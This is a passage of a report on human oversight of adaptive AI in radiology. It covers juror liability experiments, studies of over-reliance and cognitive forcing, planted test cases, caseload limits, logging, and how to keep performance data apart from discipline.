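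Two experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and whose patient then had a bad outcome. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not clearly improve their judgement of the doctor. Following AI advice therefore seems less legally risky than many doctors fear.

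In a second experiment, published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked participants to imagine serving on a jury in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

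Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right, but they were not clearly more lenient when it had made the same mistake as she had. They tended to be more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, perhaps because they then understood why a radiologist might disregard it.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and neither experiment involved adaptive AI. Still, the results suggest that fear of liability could weaken oversight. If a radiologist overrides the software and is wrong, a jury may hold the recorded override against her, whereas if she accepts a wrong answer, the record shows that the software was wrong too. She may therefore over-rely on the software to protect herself. Jurors might be even harsher towards a hospital whose software had predicted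 the radiologist's mistake, but neither experiment tested that.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They don't reliably recognise bad advice, and they may override good advice in biased ways. He also argues that a formal overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can then adopt software it shouldn't use at all, and blame the overseer when the software fails.

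Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and decide whether to approve it. This would shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to use the algorithm. A hospital, for example, would have to test whether its radiologists catch the software's errors before adopting the software, instead of assuming that they do.

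The strongest defence of oversight rules is that they give someone the power to stop a system when its developers have missed a problem. Tests before deployment can't cover every new scanner or unusual patient, and without the duty nobody would be authorised to intervene when the system fails on one. Article 14 also requires providers to make oversight possible, which gives regulators a reason to act against a provider whose stop button doesn't work. A weak rule may be worth having even if people catch only a few errors, because some of those errors could be very serious.

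The AI Act partly addresses Green's second criticism. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a human overseer. But these safeguards don't address his first criticism. If authorities accept a job description and a training certificate as proof of effective oversight, an ineffective overseer will still make the system look safer than it is. The oversight rule would be much easier to defend if authorities asked what share of known errors overseers catch, although the Act sets no minimum.

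### Performance data as evidence

An adaptive system stores information about human error that courts rarely have, such as an estimate, made beforehand, of how likely the error was. In the earlier example, the software estimated a 40% chance that the radiologist would misread the image and didn't tell her. The record helps her if it shows that the hospital had reason to expect errors and kept sending her work, but it hurts her if it also shows that she signed the report after four seconds without opening the earlier scans.

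The same log can be evidence of good management by the hospital if staff responded to alerts with breaks or second readings. If nobody responded to many of the alerts, the log would suggest that the hospital knew about the risk and did nothing. But most alarms are false when impairment is rare, so a hospital that didn't act on every alarm was not necessarily careless.

The patient also has to show that a different choice would have prevented the harm. In England and most US states, the usual test is whether this is more likely than not. If the radiologist's error rate on such images is e₁ and the alternative reader's is e₂, then among the images that she misreads, the share that the alternative would have read correctly is at least

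(e₁ − e₂) / e₁,

or zero if the result is negative. This minimum applies if the two readers' errors overlap as much as possible. If their errors are unrelated, the share is 1 − e₂.

| Her error rate | Alternative reader | Minimum share read correctly | Share if errors are unrelated |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 40% | Rested colleague, 15% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 20% | Rested colleague, 15% | 25% | 85% |
| 40% | Software, 45% | 0% | 55% |

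If the software correctly estimated the radiologist's error rate at 40%, giving the image to her colleague would probably have prevented the error, however much their mistakes overlap. If her true error rate was 20%, whether this would probably have prevented the error depends on the overlap, which a court could examine only if both had read the same images. A patient who relies on the estimate therefore needs evidence that it was accurate for this radiologist, not just for the average one.

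That evidence could also count for or against the developer. Suppose the model predicted that radiologists would misread 200 of 500 images, a rate of 40%, but they misread only 100. A radiologist who lost work because the model doubled their expected errors would have good reason to challenge it. If they misread about 200, the developer could show that its predictions were accurate and that the hospital chose to ignore them. A log of the settings might show that the hospital had switched off the fatigue warnings, contrary to the vendor's instructions.

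People may respond to these risks by recording less. A vendor that stored no estimates could not face questions about them. Under the new EU directive, however, a vendor that refuses to disclose evidence it does hold can face a presumption against it. In the United States, hospitals can keep some safety reviews out of court under laws meant to encourage staff to report mistakes, but those laws are unlikely to protect records that the software creates in the ordinary course of assigning images.

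Article 26 requires a hospital to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, while data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. A missed cancer may go undiscovered for years, and under the Product Liability Directive a patient whose injury was slow to appear can have up to 25 years to bring a claim. A hospital that deleted everything after six months would often destroy the best evidence before the patient, the radiologist or the vendor knew they needed it.

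## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A log can help a court after an error has harmed a patient, but a hospital also needs ways to prevent errors. The hospital can change how the radiologist works, restrict how the software adapts to her, or control what managers do with the data.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a remedy for over-reliance. A radiologist might have to record her own reading first, wait before the software's reading appears, or click a button to see it. Each step gives her a chance to form her own opinion and compare it with the software's.

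Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, saw them after a forcing step, or worked without AI. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove:

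| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who had no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with a forcing step must have gained less from correct advice. On these averages, they were right on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

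Participants found the system more complex with a forcing step. The benefit of the step depended on how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoyed such thinking more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues got a more discouraging result in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The rest gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then set its accuracy at 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% over four successive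 blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65%. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. But scores varied so widely that a gap as large as the one in the last block would arise by chance about nine times in a hundred. The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

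The physicians' own first answers did not get worse as the AI failed, so answering first gave them a sound opinion, which they then abandoned. Their confidence in their own readings fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

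In both experiments, people who had a forcing step did worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong. The results differ only in whether the step helped at all. In the meal photographs, participants could often see the ingredient that the AI had missed. Heart sounds are harder to judge, nearly half of the physicians had no professional experience, and the physicians had an official accuracy figure to weigh against their own doubts. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, and neither experiment varied them separately.

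A hospital could still use the first answers to detect a drop in accuracy, even if the radiologist doesn't make good use of them. If she is right on 90% of images and the software on 95%, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 86% of images. If the software's accuracy falls to 80%, they agree on 74%. A quality team could spot the drop in agreement even if nobody had noticed an error, but it would then have to find out whether the software or the radiologist had got worse. Neither experiment tested this use.

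The main drawback of making users wait is the added time. The wait in the meal experiment lasted 30 seconds, which would add 50 minutes to reviewing a hundred images. Pausing only when the user's trust is high takes less time, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that such pauses reduced over-reliance.

### Planted test cases

Weapons in baggage and cancers in screening are so rare that a screener can miss many of them before anyone notices. Airports address this with threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of bags. When a security officer flags a suspected threat, the screen immediately shows whether it was a planted image. The system records every hit and miss. Many countries require airports to use it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,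 2022).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more of these images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. An officer whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test.

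The scores measure a real skill but overstate it, because officers found planted threats more often than real ones. Some planted images are easy to recognise as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that officers rated 34% of them as having visible flaws or showing an unrealistic scene. An officer who reports a suspicious shape and learns that it wasn't a planted image may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

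Hospitals can plant cases too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They gave the cases invented names and patient numbers and kept them out of the official readings. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. In ordinary work, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, though this could be due to chance.

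People seem to find more cancers when they expect more. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study, so expectation may not be the cause. If it is, a hospital might keep its radiologists alert by planting many cancer cases among the scans they read.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this idea with young adults who searched images for a letter or for blurred discs that resembled tumours. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person checked each image at first and used the time saved to check planted images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the tumour-like discs, people in the second arrangement found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with a target from those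 without one stayed about the same, so the planted images had mostly made them more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

Planted cases therefore work better as a measure of skill than as a way to improve it, and a precise measurement takes a long time. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see 100 planted cancers if the hospital planted them at a rate of 2%. If she found 80, her true detection rate could be from about 71% to 87%. Comparing her mornings with her afternoons would leave 50 cases for each, and the difference would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A department of 20 radiologists could pool its results and reduce this to about 3.5 points, but it would then know only how the average radiologist changes over the day.

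Planted cancers test whether the radiologist finds cancer, but the hospital would also have to plant wrong readings by the software to learn whether she catches its mistakes. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026), an adviser, proposes seeding known errors wherever a company relies on human reviewers, and setting thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision. He reports no test of this proposal.

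### Practice without AI

Regular unaided work should slow the loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, discusses three ways AI can harm learning. It describes the loss of an existing skill as the simplest to treat in principle, because a hospital can restore the practice that AI displaced. How much practice people need is much less clear.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated workers who delegate tasks to an AI. When they had to work without it one day in five, their final capability rose by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but remained well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. *The Institutional Window*, by contrast, concluded that radiologists would need to work on more than nine in ten cases themselves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) assumes that people learn most when the AI is only moderately reliable, so improving the AI reduces both the need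 for human skill and the chances to practise it. All three papers use theoretical models whose results depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, so a hospital can't get a reliable quota for unaided work from them.

*The enrichment paradox* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration already advises pilots to fly manually more often during quiet phases of flight. A hospital could likewise schedule reading without the software for quiet hours, when a slower reader delays fewer patients. It would still have to accept some extra errors, or pay someone to compare the reader's answers with the software's afterwards.

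An adaptive system could choose the practice cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tracking the skills of junior staff and giving them tasks slightly beyond what they can do. It also suggests asking experts for a detailed reason for each judgement, to keep them thinking. These proposals are untested. Buçinca and colleagues' 2024 work on software trained to teach its users suggests that such a system may not teach better than a simpler one.

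### Limits on pace, and second readers

European rules limit airport officers to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) compared officers who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes with officers who worked for an hour without one. Both groups maintained their performance, though the long session may have been more distressing. In a four-month field study, detection fell during a session only when the workload was high, which matches the pattern described earlier. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

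A limit on images per hour may therefore prevent more errors than a limit on hours. It would also be simple to enforce, because the software would only have to track time and count images, without estimating anyone's fatigue. The hospital would need more staff, or patients would wait longer. Officers in the field study differed considerably in how they performed and how long they wanted to work, so a radiologist should be able to stop before she reaches the limit.

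A second reader can catch one person's errors, whatever their cause. If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers will be missed by both. If each radiologist also misses half of the cancers the other misses, that figure rises to 10%. Chen and Howe cite laboratory evidence that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

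A second reader who works in the same conditions as the first could easily miss the same cancers. Evans and colleagues planted mammograms of 50 cancers in radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 15, but all six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15. Those seven were visible enough to find, so reading conditions probably mattered. If the second reader takes the batch in the opposite order, as some did in the English screening trial, the two readers will at least not both reach the same image at the end of a long session.

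Reading every image twice also doubles the number of initial readings. An adaptive system could request a second reading only when it predicts that the radiologist will do badly. This would save effort, but it is safe only if the predictions are accurate. The hospital would also need second readings of some randomly chosen images to find errors the system didn't predict.

### Telling people about the adaptation and letting them refuse it

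Disclosure would let the radiologist know why her list has become shorter. The hospital could explain the rule in advance, show a notice whenever the rule changes her list, or display the estimate itself.

Even a brief notice can change how people decide. Wildlife volunteers studied by Bondi and colleagues were more accurate when told that the software had handed over the case, but Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments after such a message. A message about the person's own expected performance, rather than about the AI, could have a larger effect, since the physicians in the heart-sound trial were quick to doubt their own correct answers. For example, a radiologist who reads that her predicted accuracy is 71% may start to accept whatever the software suggests.

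It may be better to show the radiologist the rule and each change it makes, and to let her look up the estimates after her shift. For example, the screen could state that the software takes over routine wrist images after the sixtieth case. Neither experiment tested this proposal. A hospital could test it by randomly varying the notice and comparing radiologists' accuracy on similar images.

The radiologist also needs to be able to switch the adaptation off. Doing so should return her to a fixed arrangement that the hospital has already tested, rather than leave her to read a hundred images without help. She might switch it off when she is tired and most needs it. Comparing her errors with it on and off would be misleading, because she may switch it off on unusual days. It would be fairer to offer the switch on randomly chosen shifts and compare her errors on those shifts with her errors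 on the rest.

If a radiologist contests an estimate of her performance because she believes her cases were unusually hard, someone has to check the mix of cases or test her again. For a radiologist who is right about 85% of the time, a test of 50 images has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a test of 200 has a margin of about five. A meaningful appeal could therefore take two full shifts of reading, plus the work of establishing the correct answers. Few radiologists would appeal unless the hospital paid for that time.

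### A minimum caseload and a fallback

A guaranteed caseload would help the capable new radiologist in the earlier example, who stopped getting images after an unlucky start. If the hospital guaranteed her 200 images and her true accuracy was 88%, she would have about a nine in ten chance of reading at least the required 85% correctly. The software could then base its decision on these new results.

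At least some of the guaranteed images should be chosen at random, because the images that the software normally hands over are harder than average. If her true accuracy is 80% and the software's is 85%, she would make about ten more errors than the software on the 200 images.

A minimum caseload of fairly few images can keep estimates current, but maintaining a skill may take many more. The hospital should therefore set a separate minimum for each purpose and watch her accuracy on the random images for signs of decline.

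A fallback prevents the software from acting on estimates that are little better than guesses. If a person has read 168 of 200 checked images correctly, or 84%, and the software gets 86% right, the record doesn't show which is better, because the person's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 79% to 89%. A cautious rule would change the arrangement only when that whole range is above or below the software's figure. Narrowing the margin of error to two percentage points either way would take about 1,300 checked images.

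Under such a rule, the software would often do nothing, and the hospital would lose some of the gains predicted in simulations. That seems acceptable when the estimates are as weak as Srinivasan and Thomason's estimates of people's trust. The software's default also matters, because if it keeps every image whenever it is unsure about the radiologist, she loses work just because it is unsure.

### Rewarding correct decisions instead of accepted advice

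A vendor that earns more when radiologists accept its software's suggestions has a reason to make them persuasive whether or not they are right. A hospital's contract could let the vendor record how often radiologists accept suggestions, but forbid it from training the software to increase acceptance or being paid for acceptance.

User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for measuring over-reliance. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A vendor that adjusted its design to please users could therefore increase over-reliance unintentionally.

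Rewarding accuracy is better than rewarding acceptance, but it can still favor a design that leads users to accept more of the software's errors. Suppose the software is right on 90% of images, and a radiologist accepts 85% of its correct readings and 35% of its wrong ones. After a redesign, she accepts 90% of the correct readings and 70% of the wrong ones. Her total acceptance rises from 80% to 88%. If each image has only two possible answers, her accuracy also rises, from 83% to 84%, even though she now accepts twice as many of the software's errors.

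The hospital would therefore need to measure separately how often she accepts correct readings and how often she accepts wrong ones, which again requires cases with known answers. It could reject a redesign that makes her accept many more wrong readings, even if her overall accuracy rises slightly. The hospital would sometimes give up a little accuracy this way, but she could still recognise a failure when the software gets worse.

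### Keeping performance data apart from discipline

The data that a system needs to help a radiologist could also lead her employer to deny her a promotion. If she expects that, she has reason to avoid difficult cases, and to accept a doubtful suggestion when overriding it might count against her. Her record would then be less accurate, and the software would make worse decisions from it.

European rules require extra training for airport security officers who find too few planted threats, and some airports also use the same scores to reward or penalise officers. Buser and colleagues cite a standard recommendation that a score should have consequences for an individual only if its reliability is at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted images per officer in half a year. In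 the last half-year of the study it would have taken 324, because most officers had become good at the test and their scores were hard to tell apart. About 82% of officers had seen fewer than that.

A hospital could let the software use its estimates of a radiologist's performance while hiding them from her manager, who might see only results for the whole department. If the estimates suggested she was endangering patients, a separate quality team could test her on new cases, and only the result of that test would go to her manager. This would delay action by days or weeks, so the team would need the power to arrange second readings in the meantime.

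Small departments are a problem, because a manager with three radiologists can often guess whose results lowered the average. Patients might also reasonably object that a hospital should act on any evidence that a doctor is making mistakes. The best reply is that a poor estimate is weak evidence, and the separate test gives the hospital better evidence to act on.

### Logs and tests of the whole arrangement

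A useful log would record, for each handover, the software's prediction, the rule it applied, who else was available, what the radiologist saw and what she decided. The hospital would add the correct answer once it learned it. A quality team could then check whether the predictions were right and whether a better reader was free, although the log alone would not prevent errors.

Logs have to include the software's version and settings, because a performance model can become inaccurate after either changes. But even a perfect log records only what happened under the arrangement the hospital used. To learn whether another arrangement would be better, the hospital has to test people and software together.

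AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes one such method, Joint Activity Testing. Its developers had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Some had no AI, some saw its predictions, some saw notes highlighting relevant data, and some saw both. Participants separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

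The average effect would have hidden this danger, so the developers recommend testing people with the AI at its best, at a mediocre level and at its worst. They acknowledge that these tests are slow and expensive and cannot cover every situation. The developers have an interest in promoting their own method, but the heart-sound trial supports their concern, since the physicians did worse with a failing AI than alone.

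Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for judging the result. The first requires the person and the AI together to outperform the AI alone, while the second requires them only to do no worse than the person alone. Physicians in the trial failed the first standard when the AI was 90% accurate and the second when it was 60% accurate or less. A hospital should choose its standard before a test, because a system can meet just one of them.

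Tests of an adaptive system also have to cover changes in its behaviour, such as a shorter list or a different display of the advice. After an update, the hospital could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its radiologists and compare them with the others. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists accept, it would need about 350 planted errors in each group. With ten radiologists in each group, that is 35 errors per person, which might take months.

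Few hospitals could do this after every update. In an interview published by Michigan Law, Price, who studies the regulation of medical AI, calls for monitoring how the human and the AI perform together over time, but notes that well-funded hospitals can put the most effort into getting the design right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, reports that he also wants developers to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples after it reaches the market. Software that is safe without a watchful doctor would help clinics with few doctors. But passing such a test would show little about an adaptive system in a busy department, where the radiologist's behaviour also affects the result.

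### One radiologist and a hundred images

A hospital could apply these measures, alongside the oversight duties the law imposes, to the radiologist who has a hundred images to read in a shift. This combination is a proposal, and the quantities below are illustrative.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random images per shift, which she reads before seeing the software's answer | The vendor builds the random draw, and the head of department protects her time | Her unaided accuracy holds up from year to year |
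| Two planted images per shift, some with a wrong software reading | A quality team outside her line of management | She catches more of the errors without raising more false alarms |
| A limit on images per hour | The head of department | Misses no longer rise during busy periods |
| A second reading of random images, including some that the software kept | Another radiologist | The second reader finds few serious errors, and they show no pattern |
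| A notice when the rule changes her list, and a switch to a fixed arrangement | The vendor builds them, and she decides when to use the switch | She can explain why her list changed, and is no less accurate with the notice |
| No change to her list when the estimate is uncertain | The vendor, under limits that the hospital approves | When the software does take images away, it proves more accurate than she is on similar ones |
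| No training or payment based on acceptance | The hospital's buyers, through the contract | Her acceptance of wrong readings does not rise after updates |
| Performance estimates that her manager can't open | The hospital's data protection officer | The access records show no use in appraisals |
| A log of each prediction and the reason for each handover | The vendor records it, and the quality team reviews it | Predicted error rates match the actual ones |
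| A test of radiologists and software together before and after each change | The hospital, with the vendor's help | Joint results meet the standard that the hospital chose beforehand |

The random images should come first because several other measures depend on their data. Over 200 shifts they would produce 2,000 readings. If she is right on about 88% of them, the hospital would know her overall accuracy to within one and a half percentage points. The difference between her mornings and her afternoons would have a margin of nearly three points. That is about as large as the drop in readers' scores, on a similar scale, after a day's work in the fracture experiment by Krupinski and colleagues.

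So after a year, the hospital would barely know whether she reads images worse in the afternoon. Until it knows, the software should treat her the same all day and hand over images based on their difficulty. It could still ask everyone to stop after a set number of images, since that doesn't require estimating each person's performance.

Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each of those 2,000 images. If a panel spent five minutes on each, it would need nearly 170 hours to assess one radiologist. The hospital could have the panel check a random quarter of the images, but the margins of error would double. For a small department, this much work may be a good reason to buy software that doesn't adapt to individuals.

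### Where the safeguards conflict

Each safeguard takes time or attention that the others also need. A radiologist who reads ten extra images, answers before seeing advice and explains her overrides works a longer day, which may be what made her less accurate in the first place. The hospital should count this work towards her hourly limit. If it adds the measures to an already full worklist, it may have to test whether they cause more errors than they prevent.

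Openness can also spoil a measurement, because a radiologist who knew which images were planted would learn to pass the test, much as drivers learned to silence an alarm. Keeping the whole programme secret would be hard to justify, and it isn't necessary. The radiologists in the mammography study had agreed to take part but did not know which cases the researchers had planted. A hospital could likewise announce the programme and how often it plants cases, then reveal each planted case after the radiologist has filed her answer.

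A random caseload conflicts with the interests of some current patients. When the software is more accurate on an image, a random draw may still give the patient the less accurate reader so that future patients have a skilled one. Having the software read the same image afterwards and a colleague settle disagreements removes much of this conflict but adds to the colleague's workload. The hospital could also leave urgent cases out of the draw, but it would then learn nothing about her accuracy on them.

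The conflict over privacy is harder to resolve, because a more accurate performance model may need more intimate data. An eye tracker could show that the radiologist skipped part of an image, and a heart sensor might detect strain, but both also record things unrelated to her reading. Hiding the data from her manager doesn't remove the intrusion, since the system still monitors her all day. Before installing either sensor, the hospital could run a short trial with volunteers and compare predictions made with and without it. If a count of the images she has read predicts errors almost as well as an eye tracker, the hospital has no good reason to record where she looks.
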